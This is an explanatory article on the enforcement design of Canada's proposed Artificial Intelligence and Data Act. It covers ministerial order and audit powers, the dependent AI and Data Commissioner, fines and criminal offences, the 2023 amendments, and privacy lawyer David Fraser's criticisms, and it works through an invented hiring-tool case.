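# David Fraser on how Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have been enforced

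## The 2022 bill and the powers it gave the Minister and the Commissioner

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as the third part of a larger bill, C-27. The first two parts would have replaced the country's private-sector privacy statute and set up a tribunal for privacy cases. No province or territory had yet tabled a bill like AIDA, according to the law firm BLG (2022). AIDA never became law because the prorogation of Parliament (the formal end of a session) in January 2025 ended every bill still before the House. Critics objected, among other things, to its enforcement design, which would have given a cabinet minister almost all supervision and made the new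 AI and Data Commissioner one of that minister's officials.

David Fraser, a privacy and technology lawyer at McInnes Cooper in Halifax, was among those critics. He teaches internet and media law at Dalhousie University and once chaired the Canadian Bar Association's national section on privacy and access law. He comments on new legislation on his Canadian Privacy Law Blog, often by posting the text of a YouTube video. He also has clients with a stake in the subject. According to his McInnes Cooper profile, he regularly advises Google and has represented it before the federal Privacy Commissioner, including over the WiFi data that its Street View cars collected in Canada.

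### What AIDA required of companies

*Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written by researchers at the Library of Parliament, goes through the bill section by section as it stood at first reading. It describes a short statute of 41 sections. Part 1 regulated companies, and Part 2 created a few serious criminal offences.

AIDA covered designing, developing, running or supplying an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade, and handling data about human activities for those purposes. It did not apply to federal government institutions, or to products and services controlled by the defence minister or the two main intelligence agencies. Regulations could exempt other federal or provincial bodies.

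Most of the duties applied to "high-impact systems", a term the bill left for regulations to define. Whoever designed, developed or supplied an AI system had to determine whether it was high-impact. If it was, that person had to assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, then monitor whether the safeguards were in use and working. Anyone supplying or operating such a system had to publish a plain-language description of its purpose, output and safeguards. If use of the system caused or was likely to cause material harm, the person responsible had to notify the Minister as soon as feasible.

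The bill defined "harm" as physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, or financial loss. It separately defined "biased output" as content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground of discrimination listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act.

Companies would also have had to keep records describing their safeguards "in general terms" and giving the reasons for their assessment of whether a system was high-impact. Since each company would have classified its own systems, an outsider checking a classification would naturally have started with those reasons.

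### The Minister's orders

Under sections 13 and 14, the Minister could order anyone carrying on a regulated activity to hand over the required records. One of the grounds for such an order was a reasonable belief that a high-impact system could lead to harm or biased output.

The test for ordering an audit, under section 15, was stricter. The Minister had to have reasonable grounds to believe that someone had breached one of the duties or disobeyed an order for records. Canadian courts place "reasonable grounds to believe" above suspicion and below proof on the balance of probabilities. The Minister could order the company to audit itself or to hire an independent auditor. The company had to pay in either case, the auditor had to have qualifications set by regulation, and the report went to the Minister.

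Section 16, which was broadly worded, then let the Minister order the company to carry out any measure specified in the order to address anything in the audit report. According to Charland and colleagues, the measure had to address something in the report, but the Minister did not first have to establish a breach.

The Minister's most drastic power, in section 17, was to order someone to stop using or supplying a high-impact system. The Minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system's use gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm". Discrimination alone would not have met this test, because section 17 mentions only harm, while the records power covers both harm and biased output. The Minister would have had to point to an injury, psychological harm, or a loss of property or money that someone was about to suffer.

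The Minister also had three powers over publicity. Section 18 allowed the Minister to make a company publish information about its duties or about an audit. Section 27 allowed the Minister to publish information about a breach to encourage compliance, if the Minister considered this to be in the public interest. Section 28 allowed the Minister to publish information about a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, if publication was essential to prevent that harm. None of these powers covered confidential business information.

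If a company ignored an order, the Minister could have filed a certified copy in the Federal Court under section 20, making it enforceable as an order of that court. No judge would have had to approve the order on its merits first. The company could still have asked the Federal Court for judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a federal minister's decision, but the court would mainly have considered whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. The company could not have appealed to the bill's new tribunal, which would have handled only appeals and penalties under the privacy part.

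### Where the Commissioner stood

Section 33 provided that the Minister "may" designate a senior official as the AI and Data Commissioner and "may" delegate powers to that person. AIDA could therefore have operated with no Commissioner, or with one who held only some of the Minister's powers. The Commissioner had no independent enforcement power and could use the Minister's powers under Part 1 only if the Minister delegated them. The Minister could not delegate the power to make regulations.

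The Minister would have chosen the Commissioner and been the Commissioner's superior. An unsigned article by Fraser's firm, McInnes Cooper (2025), describes the Commissioner as a civil servant reporting to the Minister of Industry. Charland and colleagues mention no fixed term or grounds for dismissal, so a Minister unhappy with the Commissioner could probably have designated another official or taken the delegated powers back.

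Other offices with roles in the same bill had more protection from the government of the day. Cabinet would have appointed members of the privacy tribunal for terms of up to five years and could have removed them only for cause. The Privacy Commissioner, who would have investigated under the privacy part, is an officer of Parliament, and Philippe Dufresne took the post in June 2022 for a seven-year term. The drafters evidently knew how to make a decision-maker independent, but they chose a different arrangement for AI. Whether that was a sensible choice for a new field became a main point of dispute in 2023 and 2024.

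Cabinet, acting formally as the Governor in Council, kept the decisions that would have given AIDA most of its content.

| Decision | Who would have made it under the 2022 text |
|---|---|
| When AIDA came into force, and which minister ran it | Cabinet |
| What counted as a high-impact system, and as material harm | Cabinet, by regulation |
| Whether to have administrative monetary penalties, and how large | Cabinet, by regulation |
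| Detailed rules on records, harm notices and published descriptions | The Minister, by regulation, with no delegation possible |
| Whether to have a Commissioner, and with which powers | The Minister |
| Orders for records, audits, corrections, publication or a halt | The Minister, or the Commissioner under delegation |
| Filing an order in the Federal Court, or publishing a breach | The Minister, or the Commissioner under delegation |

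The Minister could also have set up an advisory committee, published its advice, and designated analysts to help with enforcement under the Minister. Neither the committee nor the analysts would have limited the Minister's discretion.

### An invented case: the hiring tool

Suppose a Winnipeg company sells employers in several provinces a tool that ranks job applicants, and a newspaper reports that the tool pushes people over 55 down the list. Suppose also that cabinet has brought AIDA into force and written its criteria so that hiring tools count as high-impact, since the case could not begin without both decisions.

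After the Minister or an analyst reads the news report, the Minister orders the company to produce its records, or the Commissioner does if the Minister has delegated this power. Age is a prohibited ground under the Canadian Human Rights Act, so the report alleges biased output, and a credible news report might well supply reasonable grounds for the order. The records show that the company accepted that its tool was high-impact and took steps against bias by sex and race, but they contain nothing on age. They describe safeguards only in general terms, so the Minister cannot tell from them whether the tool marks older people down.

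The gap suggests that the company failed to assess a risk it had a duty to assess, so the Minister or the Commissioner orders an audit by an independent auditor, whom the company hires and pays. The auditor runs matched applications through the tool and finds that those with earlier graduation dates rank lower despite equal qualifications. The report goes to the Minister, and the office that ordered the audit then orders the company, under section 16, to remove graduation dates from the ranking and test the tool again.

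The company stalls, and a national retailer is about to use the tool to fill several thousand seasonal jobs. The audit's finding of bias is not enough by itself for the Minister to stop that use. The Minister would have to reason that older applicants are about to lose wages they would otherwise have earned, that this is economic loss to individuals, and that the risk is both serious and imminent. The argument is plausible, but a company with good lawyers would contest each step. A cautious Minister might prefer another section 16 order, suspending the ranking feature until the new tests were done, because that section required only a link to the audit report.

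If the Minister makes the stop order anyway and the company keeps selling, the Minister can file the order in the Federal Court, and further sales would then defy a court. The Minister can also make the breach public. The Minister may share the findings with the Canadian Human Rights Commission or a provincial counterpart if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken, or is likely to break, the law that body enforces. The recipient must need the information for enforcement and agree in writing to keep it confidential. Fines or administrative penalties might follow separately.

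The same office would judge whether the evidence is sufficient and choose the remedy, from the first request to the stop order. If the Minister delegated all of these powers, the Commissioner would issue every order but still answer to the Minister. A different Minister, or the same one under pressure from an industry that the department exists to promote, could have dropped the matter after the newspaper report, because the order powers all use the word "may" and so did not oblige the Minister to act.

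### What Fraser said in 2022

Fraser wrote about the privacy part of Bill C-27 within days of the bill's introduction. *An overview of the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (Fraser, 2022), posted on 20 June, mentions AIDA only to say that he would "have to leave" it "to another episode". *Preparing for Canada's new Consumer Privacy Protection Act* (Fraser, 2022), posted a week later, gives businesses advice on the privacy part and does not discuss the oversight of AI. The promised episode has not been found, nor has any other comment by him from that summer on the Minister's orders or the AI and Data Commissioner. His firm published pieces on 30 June and 20 July 2022 and introduced both as being about the new privacy law.

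In his remarks on the privacy part, Fraser observed that the Privacy Commissioner would gain the power to make orders and would move "strongly towards enforcement". The Commissioner could only recommend penalties to the tribunal, which would also hear appeals from the Commissioner's findings and orders. Fraser thought that the Commissioner's formal inquiries would have "way more procedural protections" than the existing practice, including a guaranteed right to be heard, a right to counsel and public rules of procedure. In the second post, he called the tribunal essential to the privacy law's operation. He doubted that the law could take full effect in less than a year and a half, largely because the government would first have to recruit the tribunal's members and build its registry.

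AIDA provided no such tribunal for its order powers, and Charland and colleagues describe no formal inquiry before the Minister made an order. Under the same bill, a company would have dealt with an independent commissioner and an appeal body in a privacy dispute, but with a minister's department in an AI dispute. Fraser did not draw that contrast in either post. His earliest known criticism of AIDA's oversight appeared in 2023 in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *National*.

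## The penalties and criminal offences in the 2022 bill

Besides an order from the Minister, a company that breached AIDA could have faced an administrative monetary penalty, which needs no criminal prosecution, or prosecution for a regulatory offence. AIDA would also have created a few true criminal offences, which require proof of a guilty state of mind. The law firm Gowling WLG distinguishes the three in a primer on the bill. Other accounts mix them up, but the bill's text, in the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), shows which figure applies to each.

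### Administrative monetary penalties

Under section 29, the purpose of these penalties was "to promote compliance with this Part and not to punish". This wording mattered because a person charged with an offence in Canada has certain constitutional rights, including the presumption of innocence. If a penalty were really a punishment, a company could argue that it was entitled to those rights. In *Guindon v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a genuinely administrative penalty does not trigger them, even if the sum is large.

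Section 29 set no penalty amounts or maximum. Cabinet would have decided by regulation which breaches counted as violations, whether each was minor, serious or very serious, and the penalty for each. It could also have made each day of a continuing breach a separate violation, so even small daily penalties would have added up. The regulations would also have set the procedure, the available defences and any right of review or appeal.

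The bill also left open who would impose the penalties. The regulations could have allowed the Minister to designate who would do so, and BLG noted that the power might go directly to the AI and Data Commissioner. The official who ordered an audit might then also have set the resulting penalty. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* recommended giving the power to an independent tribunal.

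Some law firms nevertheless put figures on these administrative penalties. Stewart McKelvey's *Bill C-27* gives their upper limit as $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and Gowling WLG's *Guide to AIDA Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* also describes sums of up to 3% and 5% as administrative penalties. Under the bill, those percentages were limits on fines, which only a court could impose after a conviction. The mistake may come from the privacy part of Bill C-27, where the maximum administrative penalty was $10 million or 3%, as Charland and colleagues report. They call AIDA's administrative penalties "significant", but nobody could have known their size before cabinet made the regulations.

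The authorities would have had to choose between an administrative penalty and a prosecution, because section 29 did not allow both for the same act. If they had opened a case as a violation and later found it was more serious, they could not have prosecuted it as an offence.

### Regulatory offences

Section 30 made it an offence to breach any of the duties in sections 6 to 12. Most of these duties concerned high-impact systems, but some applied more broadly. Anyone using anonymised data in a regulated AI activity had to establish measures for how the data was anonymised and managed. The duty to classify systems applied to all AI systems, so a company whose only system was harmless could have committed an offence by never assessing it.

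The bill also made it an offence to obstruct the Minister, someone acting for the Minister or an independent auditor, or to give any of them false or misleading information. Section 19 required companies to obey the Minister's orders, but section 30 did not list disobedience among the offences punishable by a fine. The Minister could have filed the order in the Federal Court and relied on the law of contempt, or argued that the refusal amounted to obstruction. Administrative penalties would have applied only if the regulations extended them to disobedience.

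Prosecutors would have had to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, but not that the company intended it. The company could then have avoided conviction by showing that it "exercised due diligence to prevent the commission of the offence". Canadian courts call this strict liability, and it requires the defendant to show that it probably took all reasonable care. AIDA's record-keeping duty would have helped a careful company, since notes made at the time about risks and safeguards are better evidence than explanations prepared for trial.

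A company would also have been liable for offences committed by its employees and agents, even if nobody could identify the person at fault. It could avoid liability by proving that the offence took place without its knowledge or consent.

For a business convicted on indictment, the more serious procedure, the maximum fine was the greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue. On summary conviction, the simpler procedure, it was the greater of $5 million and 2%. An individual faced a fine at the court's discretion on indictment and up to $50,000 on summary conviction. Section 30 did not provide for prison.

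The relevant revenue was from the financial year before sentencing, not the year of the breach. A start-up that grew quickly while its case went through the courts could have faced a much higher maximum fine than when it broke the law. The bill referred to the revenue of the convicted "person" and did not mention parent companies or affiliates. Lawyers defending a multinational's small Canadian subsidiary would presumably have argued that only the subsidiary's revenue counted.

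### True criminal offences

The offences in sections 38 and 39 would have applied to any AI system, whether or not it was high-impact. They fell outside the powers of the Minister and the Commissioner, so police and prosecutors would have enforced them in the ordinary way, and an administrative penalty could not have replaced a prosecution.

Section 38 would have made it a crime to possess or use unlawfully obtained personal information in order to design, develop, use or supply an AI system. The accused had to know or believe that the information came, directly or indirectly, from an offence under federal or provincial law, or from conduct abroad that would have been an offence in Canada. A developer who merely failed to ask where a dataset came from would therefore have had a good defence. But buying medical records from a hacker to build an AI system, knowing how the hacker got them, would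 have been a crime even if the system never harmed anyone. The section did not cover data collected in breach of a privacy rule if the breach was not an offence.

Section 39 contained two crimes, and both required actual damage. The first applied to a person who, without lawful excuse, supplied an AI system knowing, or being reckless about whether, its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm to someone or substantial damage to their property. The system's use then had to cause such harm or damage. Recklessness in Canadian criminal law means seeing a risk and going ahead anyway, which is more than negligence.

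The second crime was closer to fraud. The supplier had to intend both to defraud the public and to cause an individual substantial economic loss (recklessness was not enough), and the system's use had to cause that loss.

A business convicted of any of these crimes on indictment would have faced a maximum fine of $25 million or 5% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. On summary conviction, the maximum would have been the greater of $20 million or 4%. Individuals could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day on indictment, or two years less a day on summary conviction. Instead of or in addition to prison, a court could have fined them up to $100,000 on summary conviction, or any amount on indictment.

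The invented Winnipeg company's hiring tool ranked older applicants lower. The company's failure to assess the risk of age bias could have been a regulatory offence, unless it proved due diligence, or a violation if the regulations made it one. The failure would probably not have been a true crime, because the applicants' lost wages were an economic loss and the company did not intend to defraud anyone. If its managers had knowingly trained the tool on stolen personnel files, they could have faced prison under section 38, even if its rankings were fair.

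### How the maximum fines worked out

Each maximum fine for a business was the greater of a fixed sum and a percentage of its revenue. For a regulatory offence prosecuted on indictment, the maximum was $10 million or 3% of revenue, so the percentage applied to businesses with revenue above about $333 million. For a true criminal offence prosecuted on indictment, it was $25 million or 5% of revenue, so the percentage applied above $500 million.

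| Conviction | Limit in the bill (the greater of) | Maximum for a firm with revenue of $100 million | Maximum for a firm with revenue of $1 billion | Revenue at which the two limits are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory offence, on indictment | $10 million and 3% | $10 million (10% of revenue) | $30 million (3%) | About $333 million |
| Regulatory offence, summary | $5 million and 2% | $5 million (5%) | $20 million (2%) | $250 million |
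| True criminal offence, on indictment | $25 million and 5% | $25 million (25%) | $50 million (5%) | $500 million |
| True criminal offence, summary | $20 million and 4% | $20 million (20%) | $40 million (4%) | $500 million |

The smaller firm's maximum fine was lower in dollars but a much larger share of its revenue. That share rises quickly for very small companies. A start-up with revenue of $2 million could have been fined up to $10 million, five times its annual revenue, for a regulatory offence on indictment.

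The fines in the bill were maximums, and a court would rarely have imposed anything close to them on a small company. When sentencing an organisation, judges must consider the effect on its economic viability and its employees' jobs under the Criminal Code. Still, a small company taking legal advice in 2022 would have heard about the maximum first, and it had no AIDA sentencing decisions to help it estimate a realistic fine.

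### Fraser on the same figures in the privacy part

Fraser has made no known comment on AIDA's own penalties or offences. His posts up to December 2022 on privacylawyer.ca's *Where to find me* (2022) page do not discuss them, nor does McInnes Cooper's 2025 article on the lessons of AIDA.

Fraser did comment on the privacy part of the bill, whose penalties used the same pairs of numbers. He called them "potentially huge" and suspected that the government had "pulled" the big numbers "out of the air" so that politicians could describe them as the most punitive in the G7. He also pointed out that a prosecution brings the usual protections of criminal procedure, including proof beyond reasonable doubt. A week later he wrote that the penalties, together with the cost of investigations and hearings, should be enough to persuade organisations to improve their privacy practices.

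If the government did choose the figures for political effect, the same doubt applies to AIDA's fines, but Fraser did not draw that conclusion himself. In *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), a post on privacylawyer.ca, he reports that the privacy bill C-36, introduced after the 2022 bill died, has the same maximums of $10 million or 3% and $25 million or 5%, and says that the penalties "can be enormous". He is glad that C-36 contains no AI legislation, which he thinks did not belong in Bill C-27.

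### Large fines for undefined duties

The criticism that AIDA attached heavy penalties to unclear duties came from other lawyers. Teresa Scassa, in *Regulating AI in Canada*, found the bill "challenging to fully understand" because it left so many obligations, and the definition of high-impact AI, to regulations. *Amendments Submitted Regarding Canada's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, pointed out that businesses would have had to classify their own systems without a clear definition.

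If a company concluded in good faith that its system was not high-impact and the authorities disagreed, that one mistake could have led to three or four offences, each with its own maximum fine. The company would probably have established no measures against the risks, monitored nothing and published no description of the system. If the system then caused material harm, the company would not have notified the Minister either.

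The due-diligence defence would have softened this considerably. A company that had studied the criteria, taken advice and recorded its reasons would have had a fair chance of acquittal even if it had reached the wrong answer. But it would have had to pay for that work and prove its care in court. It could not have counted on the same defence against an administrative penalty, because the regulations would have determined which defences applied. Some companies might have treated every borderline system as high-impact, or kept a product out of Canada. Small companies would have had the most reason to do so, because the fixed sums were large relative to their revenue.

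The uncertainty mostly concerned the regulatory offences and the administrative penalties. The true criminal offences carried the largest fines, but they did not depend on the definition of a high-impact system. Courts would still have had to interpret words such as "serious" and "substantial", as they do elsewhere in criminal law.

The reply to the criticism was that regulations and consultation would come before enforcement. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented AIDA as "the first step towards a new regulatory system". In evidence to the Commons industry committee, available on openparliament.ca, the lawyer Carole Piovesan called the missing definition "the most striking omission" in the bill and said that any regulations would need careful consultation, as the companion document contemplated.

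The bill's structure supports much of this reply. No system could have been high-impact until cabinet had set the criteria, so nobody could have been convicted before then of failing to reduce the risks of such a system. Cabinet could also have waited to bring the offences into force until companies had time to prepare.

AIDA did not require consultation or a minimum period between the final regulations and the first prosecution. Under cabinet policy, federal departments normally publish draft regulations for comment, but AIDA did not make this a legal duty. Companies were already designing products they expected to sell for years, and they could not yet tell which ones the criteria in the regulations would cover. Parliament would have approved the fines without seeing those criteria, and a later cabinet could have widened the criteria by regulation, exposing more companies to a $10 million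 fine without a new vote in Parliament.

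## The debate of 2023 and 2024 over whether the bill could be repaired

In the autumn of 2023, the House of Commons industry committee was hearing witnesses on Bill C-27, and the Minister had promised amendments to AIDA. In *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI*, published in National Magazine that November, Fraser said it was too early for Canada to design its own kind of AI law and that larger economies should go first. He called Canada "a very small market" and thought it "far-fetched to think that we could be the tail that wags the dog". He also wanted Canadian law to work more easily with international standards. Otherwise, a company selling the same software in Winnipeg and Berlin might have to assess and document it twice, under different rules.

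Fraser accepted that someone "could rationally take the position" that regulations would fix AIDA, since a government can change them faster than a statute. But he feared that "we're going to regret this" and said the Act had "structural issues" that were "really problematic". Regulations could have defined a high-impact system, but Parliament would have had to amend the bill to make the AI and Data Commissioner an officer of Parliament, who, like the Auditor General, reports to Parliament and not to a minister.

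The reporter does not specify which structural issues Fraser had in mind and quotes nothing from him about the Commissioner. The article turns to him just after another lawyer, Barry Sookman of McCarthy Tétrault, complains that AIDA would give one ministry all the authority over AI. The reporter calls this "a widely held view in the legal community", which places Fraser among the critics of the enforcement model, but in the reporter's words rather than his own. Others in the article raised different structural problems. Scassa, for example, doubted that the federal power over trade could support the Act.

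Fraser was speaking only for himself. The Canadian Bar Association's privacy and access section, which he had once chaired, was still working on its submission on AIDA.

### The government's case for a departmental commissioner

The Government of Canada had defended its design earlier in 2023, in the companion document to AIDA. It argued that AI regulation was new and would change quickly, so decisions about individual companies would also shape policy. The officials making those decisions would therefore need to work closely with policy officials "in the early years of the framework under the direction of the Minister". The Commissioner's office would be separate from the other work of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. It would build expertise, support other regulators and study the wider effects of AI.

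The government also promised to introduce enforcement gradually. It planned six months of consultation after the bill passed, a year to draft regulations, three months of consultation on the drafts and three more before they took effect. That meant AIDA would not apply before 2025. For the first few years after that, the Commissioner would mainly educate companies and help them comply voluntarily. Administrative monetary penalties would come only when the industry and the rules had "sufficiently matured". They might then be used, for example, for clear violations where other efforts had failed.

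The Minister's only role in prosecutions would have been to refer cases to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada, which would have decided whether to proceed. This would have limited the Minister's power to punish a company. It would have given less protection against a Minister who preferred to do nothing, because prosecutors might never have heard about a missing risk assessment unless the Minister's officials told them.

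The hypothetical Winnipeg hiring tool, which ranked older applicants lower because it used graduation dates, shows why the government wanted to keep policy and enforcement together. An employer might say the dates measure experience, while a rejected applicant might say they reveal age. The first decision on that question would affect every company selling recruitment software, and officials who had helped write the regulations would know what the rules were meant to achieve.

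But the Minister could have explained the policy in published guidelines, which section 32 allowed, and left an independent commissioner to apply them. An independent office could also have started with education and moved to enforcement later. The Minister needed to direct the commissioner only if the government wanted the Minister to have the final say over a particular company. The government justified that control by citing the needs of the early years, yet AIDA set no date or procedure for ending it.

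### The arguments for independence

On 9 November 2023, the New Democrat MP Brian Masse asked the committee's witnesses whether the Commissioner should be an independent regulator, like the Auditor General. David Young, a privacy lawyer, replied that the Commissioner should be independent, "absolutely, and appointed by Parliament", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #96 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He gave no reasons, and he had limited his opening statement to the privacy part of the bill.

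Alexander Jarvie, a technology lawyer at Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg, argued for an independent regulator in his opening statement in the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting* (2023). He said that AIDA left so much to regulations that people would be sceptical about the lack of parliamentary oversight, and that an independent regulator would counterbalance this and help them trust the system. He later told Masse that some independence was "imperative" and that an officer of Parliament sounded like a good way to achieve it, provided the Commissioner was at arm's length from the ministry.

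Independence would have solved only part of Jarvie's problem. Cabinet would still have written the criteria for high-impact systems, and no commissioner could have stopped it from leaving out hiring tools. An officer of Parliament could at least have criticised that choice in public, which a departmental official normally cannot do. Sookman suggested a more direct remedy. IT World Canada's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told* reports that he praised a British private member's bill that required Parliament to approve a minister's AI regulations, and that he wanted the same rule in AIDA.

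Christelle Tessono, a researcher at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, was more concerned with who would start an investigation. "Concentrate power in the hands of the minister and problems will follow," she said in National Magazine's *Canada sits on the fence about regulating AI*. She noted that the Privacy Commissioner's office had begun its own study of ChatGPT in spring 2023, and that the Minister had not. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Privacy Commissioner already had a law to enforce and the Minister did not yet have AIDA. But it shows that an office with its own powers, which the AI and Data Commissioner lacked, can start an investigation without asking the government.

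In the hiring-tool case, the Minister's control would probably have mattered most if the Minister had dropped the case, perhaps to protect a company that ISED had funded. The company could have challenged an unfair order in court, but the rejected applicants would have been in a much weaker position, because they might not have known that software had ranked them. The government noted in the companion document that people subject to AI bias "may never be aware that it has occurred".

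A minister could also be too eager to act. After a bad news story, the Minister might pick an unpopular company for an audit and leave its competitors alone, as long as there were reasonable grounds to suspect that the company had breached the Act. Businesses therefore had their own reasons to want an independent commissioner. Rachel Curran of Meta told the committee that having the Commissioner report to Parliament was "a great idea", according to openparliament.ca. All of these arguments are about incentives, and they can't be tested against any minister's record because AIDA never took effect.

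Sookman objected to a single ministry for a different reason. He thought the Justice Minister should regulate AI in the courts and the Minister of Employment should regulate it at work, and he expected AIDA's structure to cause inefficiency and overlap. Making the Commissioner independent would not have solved this, because one office would still have covered every sector. Having the Minister of Employment regulate the hiring tool would have brought in more knowledge of workplaces and removed the conflict between regulating the AI industry and promoting it, but a politician would still have decided the case. Sookman objected to that too. He told the committee that the Commissioner should not report to the Minister, and he called AIDA "an affront to Parliamentary sovereignty".

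### What the November 2023 amendments changed

On 28 November 2023, the Minister gave the committee the text of his amendments. In the accompanying guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) acknowledged complaints that AIDA gave the Minister too many powers and that enforcing it might conflict with the department's economic priorities. The amendments would have given the Commissioner direct power to investigate but left the main remedies with the Minister. They were still only proposals when the bill died.

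| Power | 2022 text | With the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents from a company | Minister | Commissioner |
| Order a company to arrange an audit | Minister | Commissioner |
| Carry out an audit, enter business premises and test systems | No such power | Commissioner |
| Share findings with other regulators | Minister | Commissioner |
| Order an audited company to correct a breach | Minister | Minister |
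| Stop the use of a dangerous system | Minister | Minister |
| Publish a breach, or make a company publish information | Minister | Minister |
| Choose the Commissioner | Minister | Minister |

The Commissioner could have begun an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to. If the Minister requested an audit, the Commissioner would have had to carry it out when those grounds existed or give written reasons for refusing. The amendments gave the Minister no power to stop an audit. Companies would still have paid for audits that they or an independent auditor carried out, but not for those the Commissioner carried out.

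Some of the companies that AIDA would have regulated worried about the new audit powers. Curran objected that the Commissioner could access user data remotely, a power she called "unprecedented in liberal democracies". The amendments allowed remote entry to private systems only with the knowledge of the owner or person in charge, and only for as long as the audit required. Her description was too strong, because Canada's Cannabis Act already gave inspectors a very similar power, although an AI company's systems could hold far more personal data than a cannabis grower's.

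The amendments would have replaced the undefined category of high-impact systems with a list of seven uses, including recruitment and hiring, so the Winnipeg company would have known from the start that its hiring tool was covered. Cabinet could have changed the list by regulation, but only after considering factors such as the severity of the possible harm and whether another law already dealt with it.

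After the newspaper report, the Commissioner could have demanded the company's assessment of its own system and would have had to say in writing, with reasons, whether the assessment was correct. If the Commissioner had agreed that a borderline system was not high-impact, the company would have had strong evidence of due diligence in any later prosecution.

The Commissioner could then have tested the tool and found the age bias without the Minister's approval. But only the Minister could have ordered the company to remove graduation dates, unless the Minister had delegated that power. If the Minister did nothing, the Commissioner could have passed the findings to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The Commissioner would also have had to publish an annual report on enforcement, but the amendments did not require the Commissioner to name companies in it or explain why the Minister had not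 acted.

The amended section 16 also limited the orders the Minister could make after an audit to those that brought a company into compliance or remedied a breach, but it let the Minister order a company to withdraw a system if compliance was impossible. If the Winnipeg company could not remove the age bias, the Minister could have ordered the tool withdrawn without having to show that anyone faced imminent and serious harm.

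None of this made the Commissioner's job secure. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) compares the two versions clause by clause and shows that the Minister would still have chosen a senior official of the department as Commissioner. The amendments added that the Minister would exercise the Commissioner's powers whenever nobody held the post. A Minister who disliked the Commissioner's audits could apparently have ended the appointment, left the post empty and taken over the investigations.

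### The same penalties for different duties

The amendments did not change the fines or prison terms, and they still left cabinet to set the amounts of administrative monetary penalties. But the regulatory offences depended on the duties in sections 6 to 12, all of which the amendments rewrote. Under the new duties, a company could have been fined for running a chatbot that people could mistake for a human without telling them it was an AI system. It could also have been fined for breaching duties on general-purpose systems, such as testing safeguards before release. The amendments also removed the duty to classify every AI system, and with it the offence of failing to do so.

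The amendments were supposed to give the Commissioner separate powers to investigate independently, but the offence of obstruction did not mention the Commissioner. Prosecutors would have had to argue that the Commissioner was acting on the Minister's behalf. The offence also applied only to people carrying out a "regulated activity", a term whose definition the amendments deleted. The committee could easily have corrected both problems.

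Companies reading about the amended bill could also have misjudged their risk. The amendments left the regulatory offences as strict liability offences, but Guilmain, Wagner and Antaki (2024), in *Gowling WLG Primer on AI Regulation in Canada*, wrote that prosecutors would have to prove that a regulatory offence was intentional.

### How far the amendments met the objections

The amendments partly met Fraser's wish for a law that worked with international standards. They brought the definition of an AI system closer to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and several duties closer to those in the European Union's AI Act. But no amendment could have answered his view that it was too early for Canada to design its own law. In the letter that came with the amendments, the Minister argued that delay would leave AI systems "unregulated in Canada for many more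 years". Sookman replied to this kind of argument in National Magazine, saying that since the government needed two years to write regulations anyway, it could use them to consult and pass a better bill.

That was optimistic, because a new bill would have needed regulations of its own. Tessono wanted faster action and thought Canada should adopt the EU's stricter approach. Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute agreed that the government needed to define high-impact systems before the bill passed, but she did not think the bill's flaws should stop it.

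The amendments dealt with the complaint that the Commissioner had no powers of their own, but did not provide the independence from the ministry that Young and Jarvie had both asked for. They partly addressed Sookman's concern about a single ministry by excluding medical devices that Health Canada already regulated and letting the Commissioner exchange information with other regulators. AI used by courts and employers would still have come under the Minister.

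Young and Jarvie had testified 19 days before the text came out, so their evidence did not assess the amended version. In a December 2023 letter published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA, 2023), civil society groups asked the committee for new hearings on the amendments, noting that many witnesses who wanted to discuss AIDA had already appeared. The digital rights group OpenMedia later sought changes to the amended bill and still cited the Assembly of First Nations' concern about the lack of an independent Commissioner.

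The Canadian Bar Association's privacy and access section sent the committee its letter on AIDA on 21 February 2024 (Canadian Bar Association, *Bill C-27, Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022 (AIDA)*, 2024). Fraser had known in November that the section was preparing a submission, but it is not known whether he helped write it, so its recommendations cannot be attributed to him. He has made no known comment on the Minister's amendments.

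## The lessons drawn after the bill died in 2025

Governor General Mary Simon prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025 on the advice of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who announced the same day that he would resign. Bill C-27, which contained AIDA, died with the session while the industry committee was still working through the bill's privacy part. The House of Commons could have revived the bill in a new session by passing a motion, but that possibility ended when Parliament was dissolved on 23 March, ahead of the spring election.

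The McInnes Cooper article on the lessons of AIDA appeared on 3 March, between the two events. It gives the date of prorogation as 5 January, a day too early. Some copies have no byline, but a copy of the firm's page saved in *McInnes Cooper Key Lessons*, an entry on the AI reference site Longterm Wiki, credits David Fraser and his colleague Sarah Anderson Dykema. That credit makes the article Fraser's most detailed known criticism of AIDA's oversight, although it does not separate his views from Dykema's.

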